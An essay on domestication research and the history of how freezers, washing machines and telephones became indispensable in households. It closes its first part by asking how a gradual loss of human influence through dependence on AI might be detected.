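# How household technologies become indispensable, and how creeping dependence on AI could be detected

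## How researchers study technology entering the home

Many household technologies began as optional purchases and became things that most people would struggle to live without. This happened with telephones, refrigerators and cars in rich countries, although nobody decided that it should. Since the late 1980s, researchers have studied devices in people's homes to see how it happens. They call the process domestication, a word taken from the taming of wild animals. People fit a new technology into their home, routines and values, and the technology changes them in turn. The first studies covered televisions, telephones and home computers, and later ones covered other technologies, including electric scooters and milking machines. AI assistants raise the same questions, but a household can start using one without buying or installing anything.

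### Where the approach came from

In the 1980s most television researchers analysed programmes as texts and seldom asked people how they watched. *Roger Silverstone's legacies* (Haddon, 2007) traces domestication research to a reaction against this approach, and to work in anthropology and consumption studies on why people choose, keep and display their possessions. Leslie Haddon worked on many of the British studies, so this is an insider's history. Roger Silverstone, a British media scholar, combined the two interests in a project at Brunel University on how households used information and communication technology. The project ran from 1987 to 1990, according to *Television audiences and cultural studies* (1992) by David Morley, who took part. The team made case studies of 20 nuclear families. Hardly any of this material was published, and Haddon notes that later commentators seem to know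 only one of the families.

In *Information and communication technologies and the moral economy of the household*, a chapter first published in 1992, Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley (2003) argued that televisions, telephones and computers differ from other household goods because they are both objects and media. A television is a piece of furniture that somebody chose and paid for, but it also brings in programmes, which the household has to admit or keep out. They called this double articulation. They also borrowed the anthropologist Igor Kopytoff's idea that a thing has a biography. Kopytoff's example was a car in Africa, whose biography would cover who raised the money for it, who borrows it, which mechanics repair it and what becomes of it when it collapses. Much domestication research consists of biographies of this kind.

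A second centre formed in Trondheim, Norway, around Merete Lie and Knut Sørensen. Its work drew on the British research, though histories of the field usually describe the two as parallel. In *A pragmatic approach to building a field and doing STS* (Ask, Wang and Kristiansson, 2024), Sørensen recalls finding an unpublished working paper by Silverstone's group by accident, on a table at a conference. The Norwegians first adopted the idea unchanged, then grew dissatisfied with parts of it and revised it for science and technology studies, the study of how technologies come to have the form they do. They also looked beyond the home, and Sørensen wrote about how Norway as a whole domesticated the car. Because the Norwegians started from the British work, the agreement between the two schools is weaker evidence for the theory than two independent discoveries would have been.

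### Four processes, and one family's tablet

Silverstone and his co-authors divided domestication into appropriation, objectification, incorporation and conversion. An invented family, the Brennans, and their tablet computer can illustrate each term. The family has two parents, a daughter of fourteen and a son of nine.

Appropriation is the part in which a household acquires a technology and brings it into the home. It starts before the purchase, when people imagine what they would use it for. Mrs Brennan wants a tablet to follow an evening course. Her husband thinks the old laptop is good enough, their daughter says everyone in her class has a tablet, and their son wants games. They argue for a month, agree on a price and buy a tablet, but each still has a different purpose in mind.

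In objectification, the household gives the device a physical or on-screen place that shows what it is for and whose it is. The Brennans keep the tablet on the kitchen dresser, where the parents can see what the children are doing. *The contribution of domestication research to in-home computing and media consumption* (Haddon, 2006) describes parents who put telephones, televisions and computers in the more public parts of the home for the same reason. On the tablet, the Brennans' daughter moves her own apps to the front of the first screen and puts her brother's games in a folder.

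Incorporation is the process of fitting the device into daily routines. Mr Brennan reads the news on the tablet at breakfast, the son has half an hour after homework, and the course takes up Tuesday and Thursday evenings. How a household's time is divided can matter more than how much of it is free. When a British cable company wanted to know why so few managers and professionals subscribed, Silverstone and Haddon found that their free time on weekday evenings came in periods too short to watch a film. Every package on sale included films, so many of these managers and professionals could not justify the cost.

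Conversion happens outside the home or in front of visitors. Household members show the device, talk about it, and come to judge one another by it. Mr Brennan tells a colleague that the children use the tablet mostly for schoolwork, which is only partly true. Haddon gives real cases. Some people who worked from home in the 1990s left their equipment in full view so that visitors would not think they were unemployed. Some households, mainly middle-class ones, refused satellite dishes because of what the neighbours would conclude about their viewing habits.

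The labels are not always used consistently. *Domestication analysis and a case study of children's experience of smartphones* (Haddon, 2016) follows the usual sense, tying objectification mainly to space and incorporation mainly to time, but *Domestication analysis, objects of study, and the centrality of technologies* (Haddon, 2011) reverses the two.

### The household's values and the market's

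The Brennans' half-hour rule rests on the parents' beliefs about schooling and fairness. Silverstone and colleagues called the household a moral economy because it is an economic unit whose members earn, buy and work by their own values, which differ from those of the market. The household gives the goods it buys a meaning separate from their price. The anthropologists Jonathan Parry and Maurice Bloch had made a similar argument about money, whose meaning changes as it passes from trade into family life. For Silverstone and colleagues, the household's autonomy and identity depend on giving goods its own meaning, as does the basic trust in everyday life that the sociologist Anthony Giddens calls ontological security. Media make that trust harder to maintain because they bring the outside world into the home.

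The founding chapter acknowledged that a home computer might unsettle family routines, but said that households usually changed the computer far more than it changed their routines. That was a fair reading when only a minority of European homes had a computer. Any study of dependence has to test this assumption, though, because people become dependent when their routines have changed and cannot easily change back.

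Silverstone later added commodification, the process by which a technology comes onto the market with an image, a price and claims about its use. Silverstone and Haddon (1996), in *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies*, treated it as the link between design and domestication. Their example, taken from the design historian Adrian Forty, was the radio. A 1924 set displayed its wires and valves. Once radio became a mass product, manufacturers hid the works in a wooden cabinet that suited the living room, and later sold futuristic bakelite cases. Silverstone and Haddon used the term pre-domestication for designers' attempts to anticipate a device's place in the home. In the Brennans' case, an advertisement with a family on a sofa and a menu of parental controls had already presented the product as suited to a family home before the argument in the kitchen.

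Designers can guess wrong about what buyers will want. In the early 1990s the Dutch company Philips launched CD-i, a player for interactive discs that looked like a video recorder. Based on its market research, Philips expected the buyers to be people who wanted to improve themselves. The actual buyers wanted different software, and Philips had to rethink its plans.

### How devices change their role or lose it

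Silverstone and colleagues described their four elements as "non-discrete" because they overlap in practice. Peil and Röser (2023), in *Conceptualizing re-domestication*, describe an open cycle, and their evidence shows why a fixed sequence would mislead. That evidence comes from a German panel of 25 couples whom Jutta Röser's team interviewed in 2008, 2011, 2013 and 2016.

In 2008 most of the couples used the Internet on a desktop computer set apart in a study, a basement or a niche in the hall. Wireless networks had been available since 2002 and some couples owned laptops, but they hardly ever moved them. They associated the Internet with work, which they felt did not belong in the living room. As both partners came to use it more, they complained of spending their evenings apart. They tried putting computers in the living room or the kitchen, and by 2011 a slight majority had an arrangement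 like this. By 2013 most were going online from portable devices anywhere in the home, and by 2016 this was how they usually did it. A change in routine had led the couples to move the device, and its new position then allowed further routines, such as browsing in front of the television.

Peil and Röser call a change on this scale re-domestication. They reserve the term for a period of intense change in which people renegotiate how a medium fits into their life at home, so replacing a phone with a better one does not count. Other researchers use it more loosely, for instance for any shift in the meaning of text messages once newer apps arrive, or for people's return to a social media feature after a break. In Peil and Röser's panel, upheavals in the couples' lives were the strongest trigger. New parents, short of time and often stuck at home, shopped online and fitted their viewing around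 the baby. Some women who had left online tasks to their husbands or partners learned to do them only after a separation or a death.

Peil and Röser conclude from this that new technology is necessary for re-domestication but does not cause it. Their best argument is that people had owned laptops for years without making use of their portability. But smartphones and tablets spread during the same period, and a laptop is a poor substitute for a phone, so a study of 25 couples cannot establish how much of the change was due to the devices. For comparison, commercial television channels in Germany received licences from 1984, but Peil and Röser date the re-domestication of television to about ten years later, when people had come to take round-the-clock viewing for granted.

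People also give technologies up, which Norwegian researchers called de-domestication or dis-domestication. The German panel included one woman who had gone online reluctantly for her job and cut her Internet use radically when she retired. In his 2011 article Haddon pointed out that giving up a technology is easier when another device can do the same job, although the old technology may instead survive in a smaller role, as radio did after television. He also cited a finding that in 1996 people in the United States were dropping the Internet at the same rate as others were taking it up, which turned out not to be a sign that it was failing.

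### Interviews, tours, diaries and return visits

Researchers mainly use long interviews. *Methodological considerations in the UK* (Haddon, 1998) describes their use in a three-year programme at Sussex University, which followed the Brunel project and spent a year each on teleworkers, lone parents and people aged 60 to 75. The researcher normally visited twice and saw couples together and apart. Such interviews reveal reasons, disagreements and household rules, but they are much less reliable on how often anything happens, because people forget and want to make a good impression. Some teleworkers said they managed well at home, but their partners described regular crises. In a later study, parents gave the same account of television rules until their children contradicted them. Haddon treated these contradictions as data because they revealed differences in values that a single respondent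 would have played down.

In a home tour, a resident leads the researcher from room to room and explains where things are kept. The Brunel team similarly used inventories of devices and maps of the home that family members drew. A tour gives good evidence about objectification, including devices that have ended up in a cupboard. But it shows the home on only one day, after any tidying, and the researcher still has to ask who uses what.

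Time-use diaries help researchers check what people say about their routines. At Sussex, participants wrote down their activities for a week before the interview, and Haddon compared the diaries with what they said. Some households dropped out because of the diaries, and others took many weeks to fill them in. Diaries also depend on people noticing what they do. People are likely to leave out habits they take for granted, where they would notice the device only if it were missing.

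Return visits over several years, as in Germany, are the best way to see change as it happens. Even so, the first German interviews, in 2008, relied on couples' memories of how they had acquired the Internet. These methods take time and money, which keeps samples small. When Haddon moved to the commercial cable study, he had between a quarter and a third as much time as before, and dropped the diary and the second interview.

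Researchers need withdrawal studies to see directly what people would do without the device, because none of these other methods shows it. Withdrawal studies record what people do and feel when a technology they use is absent, by accident or by design.

### From adoption to indispensability

Diffusion research, an older tradition that the American sociologist Everett Rogers made famous in the 1960s, tracks how an innovation spreads through a population. Researchers count adopters over time and compare those who start early with those who start late. The number of adopters typically follows an S-shaped curve. These counts show how fast and how widely a technology spreads, which researchers cannot learn from studying 20 or 25 households.

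These counts of adopters may be a poor guide to how people use a technology at home. The Brennans count as adopters on the day they buy the tablet, and sales figures still include them if they leave it in a drawer for the next three years. Silverstone and Haddon talked to four early users of CD-i, two of whom had abandoned the machine or passed it on within six months. They acknowledged that four people prove little, but all four would have appeared in the sales figures. Past adoption curves are also hard to apply to a new product. People in the industry could not agree whether CD-i would follow the compact disc player, the video recorder, the home computer or the games console.

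Adoption is only the first of several states that people tend to run together when they say that they "can't live without" something.

| State | What it means | The Brennans' tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The household has acquired the technology and uses it at least sometimes | The family tries it out on a Saturday |
| Reliance | Someone regularly uses it for a task that they could still do another way at modest cost | Mr Brennan reads the news on it, though the corner shop still sells the paper |
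| Dependence | Stopping would be costly, because skills, alternatives or other people's expectations have changed | The school has given up paper notices, and teachers expect a reply the same evening |
| Indispensability | Most people in a society depend on the technology, so that going without is no longer a practical choice | Schools, banks and doctors everywhere assume that a household has such a device |

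Researchers cannot tell these states apart by counting hours of use. Mrs Brennan may spend two hours a day on films and two minutes on the school's notices, but she cannot easily give up the notices. In 2011, Haddon drew a related distinction between how central a technology is to someone's life and how dependent that person is on it, though he considered the two related.

Domestication research covers adoption and reliance well but has only scattered observations on dependence. Haddon reported in 2006 that a sense of dependency came up repeatedly in the British studies, first for the fixed telephone and increasingly for the mobile phone and email. He wrote that once people had arranged their behaviour around a device, they were "locked in", much as people can be to the car, and a breakdown came as a shock. This evidence reflects what participants felt and said, and does not measure what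 they would have lost by stopping. Haddon acknowledged that few domestication studies made the consequences of a technology a main question.

Indispensability is harder to study, because much of what produces it happens outside the home. One of the most common reasons people give for not using a technology is that they can already get what they want by older means. Whether those means survive depends on schools, shops, employers and friends. A communication tool becomes harder to refuse as more of a person's acquaintances adopt it, and a public service that accepts applications only online leaves non-users with no alternative. Someone interviewing the Brennans would hear about these pressures but could not measure them. The Norwegian studies of domestication across a whole society come closer to doing so.

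### What critics have said

Most of the criticism has come from people who use the approach. The first British studies took the nuclear family as their model, and the idea of a moral economy best fits a stable household with money to spend and settled values to guide the spending. Later researchers studied lone parents, migrants and people living alone. A study of middle-class homes in China found that small flats and the one-child policy shaped media use in ways that European researchers had not had to consider. But the German panel again consisted of heterosexual couples from the broad middle class, and Haddon still listed cross-cultural comparison among the approach's weak points in 2016. Morley, one of the approach's founders, also concedes in *Domesticating Dislocation in a World of "New" Technology* that the home is less and less a self-enclosed space.

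The approach describes well but predicts poorly, which is a more serious difficulty for anyone who wants early warning. Haddon acknowledges that it does not try to prove that social trends exist. Researchers can always add more context, and with enough of it almost any outcome looks understandable afterwards. Bias is also a risk, because domestication researchers tend to expect slow change and distrust talk of revolutions, and anyone looking for ways that families tame a device will usually find some. The approach has been better at explaining refusal. The cable study identified a definite obstacle, and the industry later sold cheaper packages without films, though Haddon did not know whether the research had influenced this.

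These limits matter more when the technology is AI. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose influence over its economy, culture and states step by step, as AI replaces human participation in them. Nobody would have to intend it, and each step could seem as sensible to the people taking it as the tablet did to the Brennans. Dependence alone is not such a loss, since most people depend on a refrigerator without losing control of their lives. The open questions are what distinguishes harmless dependence from the kind in which people lose their say, and whether anyone could detect the difference while going back is still practical.

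## The freezer and the washing machine

In the early 1970s about one British household in ten had a freezer, and just over half the population had a washing machine at home. Both appliances are now close to universal, but they became necessary in different ways. Shops and food manufacturers reorganised the food supply around the home freezer, until it was awkward to live without one. The washing machine changed how often people washed their clothes, and it took trade from the laundresses and commercial laundries that had offered an alternative.

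### Three reasons to own a freezer

The first home freezers in Britain, in the 1960s, mostly served people who grew food. Shops sold little or no frozen food, and a freezer let a family keep a glut of garden beans until winter. Shove and Southerton (2000), in *Defrosting the freezer*, describe this as the first of three phases of normalization, their term for how a novelty becomes an ordinary thing to own. In the second phase, a frozen-food industry developed, and people justified buying a freezer as thrifty because they could now buy food in bulk. In the third, manufacturers sold freezers mainly as a convenience. Shove and Southerton call this freezer a "time machine" because someone can shop or cook on one day and eat on another. Rinkinen, Shove and Smits, in *Cold chains in Hanoi and Bangkok* (2017), date the second phase from the 1970s and the third from the 1990s.

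The freezer changed little over these thirty years, but people's reasons for having one changed twice, which ownership figures do not show. Shove and Southerton argue that the reasons changed because food supply, household habits and other kitchen devices were changing too.

The figures are also patchy. When a member of parliament asked for regional ownership figures in the mid-1970s, the minister replied that the government's 1972–73 spending survey had no separate estimate for deep freezers, according to *Television and refrigerators* in Hansard, Parliament's official record. The best figures for those years come from *The Kitchen Revolution*, a trade article about the frozen-food retailer Bejam. The UK government's (2017) timeline of its food survey gives two early figures without exact years. City AM's *You are what you eat* reports two more from a study of 150,000 households, and Hansard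 (1995) has a separate series for pensioners.

| Date | Share of UK households with a freezer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | 3% | UK government |
| 1972 | 7.8% | *The Kitchen Revolution* |
| End of 1973 | about 10% | *The Kitchen Revolution* |
| 1974 | 15% | City AM |
| Later 1970s | 23% | UK government |
| 1979 | 32% of pensioner households | Hansard |
| 1991–92 | 75% of pensioner households | Hansard |
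| 2000 | 94% | City AM |

The apparent jump between the end of 1973 and 1974 is probably due in part to the change of source, but the long-term rise is clear. Freezers were rare in 1970, and thirty years later only about one household in seventeen lacked one.

### How the need grew outside the home

Bejam began in the late 1960s with a single warehouse in North London. Its shops sold both frozen food and the freezers to keep it in. By about 1974, according to *The Kitchen Revolution*, it had 72 shops and a cold store of 2.5 million cubic feet at Milton Keynes, and the average freezer owner spent £15 to £20 on each visit. People who bought a freezer there were likely to come back for bulk packs of food, which also gave others a reason to buy a freezer.

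Kemp (1973), in *The Home Freezer Comes Into Its Own*, estimated that the freezer centres were already selling more than £20 million worth of frozen food, and reported that the supermarket chains were responding promptly. Kemp also expected the business to gain from two other developments, less frequent shopping and large stores away from town centres. So a trade analyst could see the direction of change when only about a tenth of homes had a freezer. According to the UK government's timeline, independent grocers still had 29% of the grocery trade in 1969, and a household without cold storage could rely on a nearby shop.

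Packaging changed as well. The Society Pages, a sociology website, links the growth of cold storage at home to bigger containers, two-for-one offers and the large weekend shop, because people who can store food worry less about buying too much. It adds that the offers may instead have encouraged people to get more storage. Probably both happened. Either way, many foods are cheapest in quantities that will spoil for someone without a freezer.

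Microwave ovens and frozen ready meals made each other more useful, because a microwave could heat a frozen meal in a few minutes. In 1989, the first year the official food survey covered microwaves, 41% of households had one. By 2015/16 the figure was 93%, according to UK Housing Review's *Tenure, cars, consumer durables and second dwellings in Great Britain*.

Working hours are the usual explanation for the third phase. In *Converging Conventions of Comfort, Cleanliness and Convenience*, Shove (2002) separates devices that shorten a task from devices that store time or move it, and puts the freezer in the second group with email, the video recorder and the car. She describes a spiral in which each person uses such devices to manage a private timetable, so the timetables of family and friends overlap less. Arranging a shared meal then takes more effort, which makes convenient devices even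 more attractive.

The spiral is plausible, but the evidence that people had less time is mixed. Shove cites one American study in which people felt more rushed in 1985 than in 1965 although they had substantially more free time, and another in which full-time employees worked 138 hours a year more in 1989 than in 1969. The pensioner figures add to the doubt, because few people in those households were fitting meals around a job, yet their freezer ownership rose from 32% to 75% in about twelve years. Driving to a superstore cannot be the whole explanation either. Only 49% of pensioner households had a car or van in 1991–92, so at least a quarter had a freezer and no car. By then a freezer was useful even to people who had no special reason of their own to have one, probably because so much of what ordinary shops sold was frozen.

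### The same appliance in other countries

Histories collected by Rinkinen and colleagues show that the need for a freezer depended on more than the appliance and the money to buy one. By 1944, 85% of American homes had a refrigerator, but separate freezers became popular only in the 1950s, once companies had built up the supply of frozen food. The number of home freezers in the United States rose from about three million in 1953 to 14 million in 1965. In India, refrigerators went on sale in the 1960s but took another forty years to come into widespread use. Income was presumably part of the reason, but many people also disliked reheated leftovers and cold food, and refrigeration made sense only to a new generation.

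Rinkinen and colleagues interviewed 26 middle-class households in Bangkok and 26 in Hanoi in 2016. In most homes they photographed the inside of the fridge freezer and asked where each item came from. They were interested in the cold chain, the unbroken series of chilled or frozen stores and vehicles that food passes through from the farm to the kitchen.

Mrs Pam, a retired woman in Bangkok, said she had needed a fridge freezer since the mid-1970s, when she and her husband both worked full time and her extended family had just given up the farm that supplied their food. Much later, her neighbourhood became more expensive and prices in the local market rose. She began going to a cheaper supermarket further away when her son could drive her, and bought a larger fridge freezer so she could stock up. Her need for a fridge freezer, and later for a larger one, came from the couple's jobs and changes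 in how they got food, rather than from a wish for a better appliance.

In Hanoi, many people distrusted the food on sale after scandals over contaminated fish and reports of pesticides. Mr Dung brought pork, fish and vegetables back from his family's village, 80 kilometres away. Mrs Ngon bought seven to ten kilograms of pork at a time from people she knew had raised the pig without chemicals, and had replaced her fridge freezer with a bigger one to hold it. Both needed freezer space to avoid the modern food supply. In Bangkok, Mrs Lat needed a freezer because her family lived mostly on supermarket ready meals, while Mr Wat needed one because he cooked in batches so that his family could avoid such meals.

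A supply system can therefore create dependence even among people who object to it. The interviews do not show how common this was, because the researchers recruited through their assistants' social and professional networks and did not try to count different uses. They also met a young Bangkok couple, Muk and Pon, who managed with a small fridge freezer because they bought most of their meals from street markets, takeaways and restaurants. In Vietnam, only 49% of households had a refrigerator of any kind in 2012, so the freezer was not yet indispensable there, although many city families may have depended on one.

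### How laundry came back into the home

Ruth Schwartz Cowan, the best-known historian of the washing machine, studied what happened to middle-class American women when their household equipment changed. Her paper *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976) draws mainly on articles and advertisements in women's magazines, which she checked against statistics. The equipment changed quickly. The share of American dwellings with electricity rose from about a quarter in 1917 to about four-fifths in 1930. In 1929, researchers surveyed 100 Ford workers and found washing machines in 49 of their homes.

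Somebody still had to stand over an early electric washer to start and stop it, add the soap and put the clothes through a wringer by hand. The machine removed much of the scrubbing, but Cowan argues that the housewife gained little time, for two reasons.

The first is that housewives lost their hired help. In 1910 the United States had about 1.85 million household servants for 20.3 million households, or one for every 11. By 1920 it had about 1.41 million for 24.4 million households, or one for every 17. Magazine illustrators drew laundresses before the First World War, but by the end of the 1920s they were drawing housewives at the washtub. Cowan left open whether the machines had displaced the servants or the shortage of servants had created a market for machines. Much of the fall came before most homes had electricity, so machines cannot explain that part.

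Households without servants also used to have help with the washing. *Less Work For Mother?*, in the magazine *Invention & Technology*, describes the steam laundries that businesses had been building since the 1860s. By the 1920s they served almost every American city neighbourhood. Even some very poor families paid a laundress when the wife was disabled or worked full time. But laundries charged every week, while a washing machine was a single expense and the housewife's work was unpaid, so buying the machine looked cheaper. As more families made this calculation, laundresses and laundries lost their customers. In her later book, Cowan (1985) extended the argument to men and children, because machines had also replaced their share of the housework.

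The second reason is that there was more to wash. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to be washed. Housewives began to change both sheets each week instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding one clean one. Teenagers began to change their underwear every day. With the no-iron fabrics of the 1960s, households began to wash shirts and skirts they had been sending to the cleaner's. Some of the pressure came from businesses with products to sell. History Matters, a teaching website, reproduces a 1922 pamphlet, sponsored by a washing-machine manufacturer, in which the household adviser Christine Frederick set out the washing of clothes in fifteen steps.

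Cowan thought that standards had probably risen but said that this could not be proved, because people seldom write down how often they change the sheets. She also found that magazines of the 1920s were full of guilt about grey linen and children's dirty clothes, but acknowledged in a footnote that this might reflect new advertising techniques more than any change in how women felt.

Two estimates of the growth in washing differ widely, and the smaller has clearer sources. The best-known figure, from the *Invention & Technology* article, is that an American housewife of the 1980s washed about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had. Shove's figures imply much slower growth. American machines ran an average of 156 loads a year in 1950, at 3.6 kilograms a load, and households around 2000 washed 392 loads of 3.4 kilograms, or 2.4 times the weight. Both estimates could be true if the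 mother's generation sent out much of its washing or did it by hand.

### Did the machines save time?

Cowan's most surprising evidence came from time diaries. A study of Oregon in 1928 found that farm wives spent 61 hours a week on housework and town wives 63.4. If appliances saved time, the women in towns should have had the shorter week, because they were more likely to have electricity. Economists at Bryn Mawr College found a wider gap in the 1940s, with about 61 hours on farms and 81 in large cities. Cowan warned against comparing the studies with each other, because they counted different activities as housework, but the comparison between town and country within each study was fair.

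JoAnn Vanek, whose work Cowan used, combined the diaries from 1920 to 1970 and found that women without jobs averaged about 53 hours of housework a week, a figure that hardly changed over the period. In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), she also reported that women with jobs spent less time on housework than their mothers and grandmothers had. Time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964, according to the *Invention & Technology* article.

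Later studies have not supported the claim that hours stayed constant. Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked the old diary studies to modern surveys and estimated that the time women of prime working age spent on work in the home fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and by another 12 hours by 2005. Men's time rose by 13 hours over the whole period. Vanek had worked from published tables of diaries that the US Department of Agriculture collected between 1924 and 1932. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, recovered many of the original diaries from the National Archives, compared them with recent ones from rural women, and concluded that Vanek was wrong.

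Part of the disagreement is about whom to count. Vanek's constant figure is for women without jobs, while Ramey's is for all women of working age. The share of married women in the labour force rose from about 25% in 1950 to 50% in 1980, and the *Invention & Technology* article puts housework at about 35 hours a week for employed wives and 50 to 60 for the others. Even if neither group had changed its habits, this shift into employment would have cut the average by about five hours. Ramey found a much larger fall after 1965, though over a longer period. The shift also doesn't explain why Gershuny and Harms, who went back to Vanek's own material, disagree with her.

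So the strong claim that appliances saved American women no time has not survived, but a weaker one has. For several decades, households seem to have taken much of the benefit as cleaner clothes and lighter work instead of shorter hours. Just over half of American households had the use of an electric washer by 1941, but two-thirds of the fall in hours in Ramey's estimates came after 1965. If machines had simply cut the hours, the fall should have come sooner. Even if a machine saves time, a household depends on it once the amount of washing has grown beyond what the household could manage without it.

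### Why it is hard to wash less

By 2000 British households were running an average of 274 washes a year, or about five a week. A family could wash by hand as much as its great-grandparents did, though it would be an unpleasant day's work, but washing five loads a week by hand would be close to a part-time job. According to Radical Statistics, a British group, 54% of people had access to a washing machine at home in 1972–73, 79% ten years later and 89% in 1992–93. By 2015/16, 97% of households had one, according to UK Housing Review.

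Shove doubts that this history is one of rising standards. Since the early 1970s the share of British washing done at 90°C or above has fallen from 25% to 7%, and boiling, which housewives once thought essential, has disappeared. An earlier generation, which judged a wash by its heat and whiteness, would consider today's laundry lax. People now wash far more often, at lower temperatures, and they want their clothes to be fresh. One woman told interviewers that a garment she had washed "wasn't dirty" and did not smell, but she felt it needed freshening.

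Shove explains the change by treating laundry as several systems that change together, including the fabrics people wear, the machines and detergents, the reasons for washing, and the skills of whoever does it. Textile makers design fabrics to suit the machine, and its programmes are designed around those fabrics. People usually wash an item because they feel it has to be washed, often because it has touched the skin. They own so many clothes that they rarely wash because they have run out. A German survey found that people did not use between 20% and 40% of the clothes in their wardrobes. Most people also accept whatever comes out of the machine as clean by definition, so its designers have a good deal of influence over what "clean" means.

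She compares air conditioning, by contrast, to a ratchet. Builders who expect mechanical cooling leave out verandas, overhanging eaves and cross-ventilation, and later residents cannot easily add them. Laundry habits are not built into the house in this way, and they can change in either direction. Washing temperatures fell because detergents, fabrics and washing programmes changed together, and most households only had to choose a different setting.

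Frequency is harder to reduce. No new product would help a household wash half as often, and its members would have to overcome their own sense of what is decent and risk the disapproval of colleagues and classmates. Shove does not test this explanation, and her evidence on motives comes partly from market research for Unilever, which makes detergents. But the explanation fits her figures. Washing temperatures, which manufacturers control, fell while the number of washes rose.

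### Is there a point at which an appliance has become normal?

By most measures, Britain had finished adopting the freezer by the 1980s. Hand and Shove (2007), in *Condensing practices*, interviewed people from 40 households and found that their ways of living with it were still varied and unstable. They object to the terms "normalization" and "domestication" because both suggest that an object's role becomes fixed once it has been adopted. They describe normality as an "ongoing achievement" that people maintain through their shopping, cooking, skills and ideas about family meals, and that can therefore change.

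Slides from the same research, which Shove presented as *Transitions in Practice*, list the uses that the interviewers found coexisting. Some people froze their own produce, as in the 1960s, and some bought in bulk to save money, as in the 1970s. Others used the freezer to organise their time, to let the family serve themselves, or to keep food as a last resort. Shove and Southerton's three phases are therefore better read as reasons that accumulated than as stages that replaced one another. The need was also still growing, as households now wanted larger freezers and more of them. The Open University's *The UK experience* reports that British fridges and freezers became more efficient, but that growth in the number of households, and of appliances in each, more than cancelled out the electricity savings.

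The objection is right about how households use appliances, but it applies less well to whether they depend on them. Domestication researchers can accept much of it, since Peil and Röser already treat the process as an open cycle. And a household can completely change how it uses an appliance while needing it just as much, as Mr Wat and Mrs Lat show. But Hand and Shove do rule out assuming that an established need is permanent. People stopped boiling their washing within living memory, though it had seemed unavoidable for generations.

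### What households decided

A British family that bought a freezer in 1965 to store surplus vegetables was choosing it over bottling them or giving them away, and could have gone back to either without much trouble. A family that bought one in 1974 was choosing to save money by buying in bulk, and could still use the local shops if it changed its mind. By 2000, most families were choosing only the size and model. No household decided that shops should sell food that needs freezing, although each freezer purchase made selling it slightly more profitable. Retailers such as Bejam came closest to making that decision, but their aim was to sell more food.

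Households made one important decision about the washing machine, and they probably did not foresee all its consequences. They chose to buy a machine once rather than keep paying a laundress or a laundry, which was reasonable because they counted the housewife's time as free. But together they took away the business that kept the laundries open, so their daughters did not have the same choice. The increase in washing came from smaller changes: a second clean sheet, a shirt without a detachable collar and a teenager's daily change of underwear. A family could have refused any one of these and still kept the machine.

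## The home telephone and the mobile phone

A telephone, unlike a freezer, is useless until somebody else has one, so each household's decision about having one depends partly on what its friends and neighbours decide. Life without telephones is also better documented than life without kitchen appliances. American farm families lost about a million telephones between 1920 and 1940, and in 1975 a fire left part of Manhattan without service for three weeks.

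### How the telephone became sociable

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but it spread slowly. By an estimate from a University of Houston radio series on the history of machines, one American in 1,000 had a telephone by 1880, and about one in 70 had one in the late 1890s. By 1940 most middle-class American families had one, according to Reed's (2000) review, *America Calling*.

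The book under review, by the sociologist Claude Fischer, is the standard history of how this happened. Fischer wanted to know how private customers used the telephone, which earlier writers had mostly inferred from the technology itself. He combined national statistics with a study of the industry's marketing and detailed histories of three towns near San Francisco. *10* (2013), a research blog's entry on the book, adds that he drew on the memories of 35 elderly residents.

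The companies that promoted the telephone saw it as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed that customers would also use it for short, practical messages. In *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, Fischer (1990) used the industry's advertising to trace how long this assumption lasted. Customers chatted from early on, but the companies resisted, and their advertisements did not begin to present conversation with friends and relatives as a reason to subscribe until the 1920s. Reed notes that managers changed course after they realised that Americans were buying cars instead of telephones.

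Fischer gives customers all the credit for this change. The advertisements support him on the order of events, since the chatting came before the marketing. But advertisements are better evidence of what companies wanted than of what customers did, and Reed questions some of Fischer's sampling of documents. Users do not always make a technology sociable. An essay in LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012) describes the telephone and the car as "technologies of sociability", especially for American women, but names books and television as exceptions.

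Fischer also concluded that the telephone had not changed American culture in any major way. People used it mainly to keep in closer touch with those they already knew. *10* finds this conclusion strange, because Fischer's own evidence suggests that the telephone made it easier to organise events, so people organised more of them and saw each other more often. Both views can be right, since people may have wanted the same things as before and still filled their weeks with arrangements they could not have made by letter. Washing machines similarly led people to do more laundry by making it easier.

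### The farms that lost their telephones

Farmers had seemed ideal customers for the telephone. The newspaper article *Telephones On Farms* (December 1902) blamed isolation in perhaps nine out of ten cases where a young man left the farm for the town, and gave the telephone much of the credit for a movement back to the land. By 1920 almost 2.5 million American farms, or 38.7%, had a telephone. In Iowa the figure was 86%.

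Twenty years later the number had fallen to about 1.5 million. In *Technology's Retreat* (1987), Fischer calculated that at least a third of farm homes that once had a telephone no longer did. The number of farms fell by only about 5% over the period, so farm closures cannot explain the loss. The census figures in USDA's *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States* show how much the decline varied from place to place.

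| Share of farms with a telephone | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (without Alaska and Hawaii) | 38.7% | 34.0% | 25.0% | 38.2% | 65.0% |
| New England | 51.4% | 61.1% | 50.5% | 72.9% | 87.5% |
| Iowa | 86.1% | 84.2% | 66.6% | 81.9% | 91.7% |
| Nebraska | 76.4% | 72.5% | 43.2% | 64.8% | 80.4% |
| Arkansas | 22.7% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 10.5% | 32.4% |
| The West (without Alaska and Hawaii) | 32.0% | 34.7% | 28.0% | 50.9% | 80.7% |

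Fischer accepted that hard times contributed to the loss of farm telephones, but they don't seem to explain all of it. Farm prices collapsed soon after the First World War, and the Great Depression followed. Nearly two-thirds of the lost telephones disappeared during the 1930s, but about 360,000 had already gone by the 1930 census, only months after the stock market crash. Farmers were also still buying other things. By 1940, 58.5% of farm homes had a radio, according to USDA's *Farm Facilities Roads and Farm Machinery*, while only a quarter of farms had a telephone.

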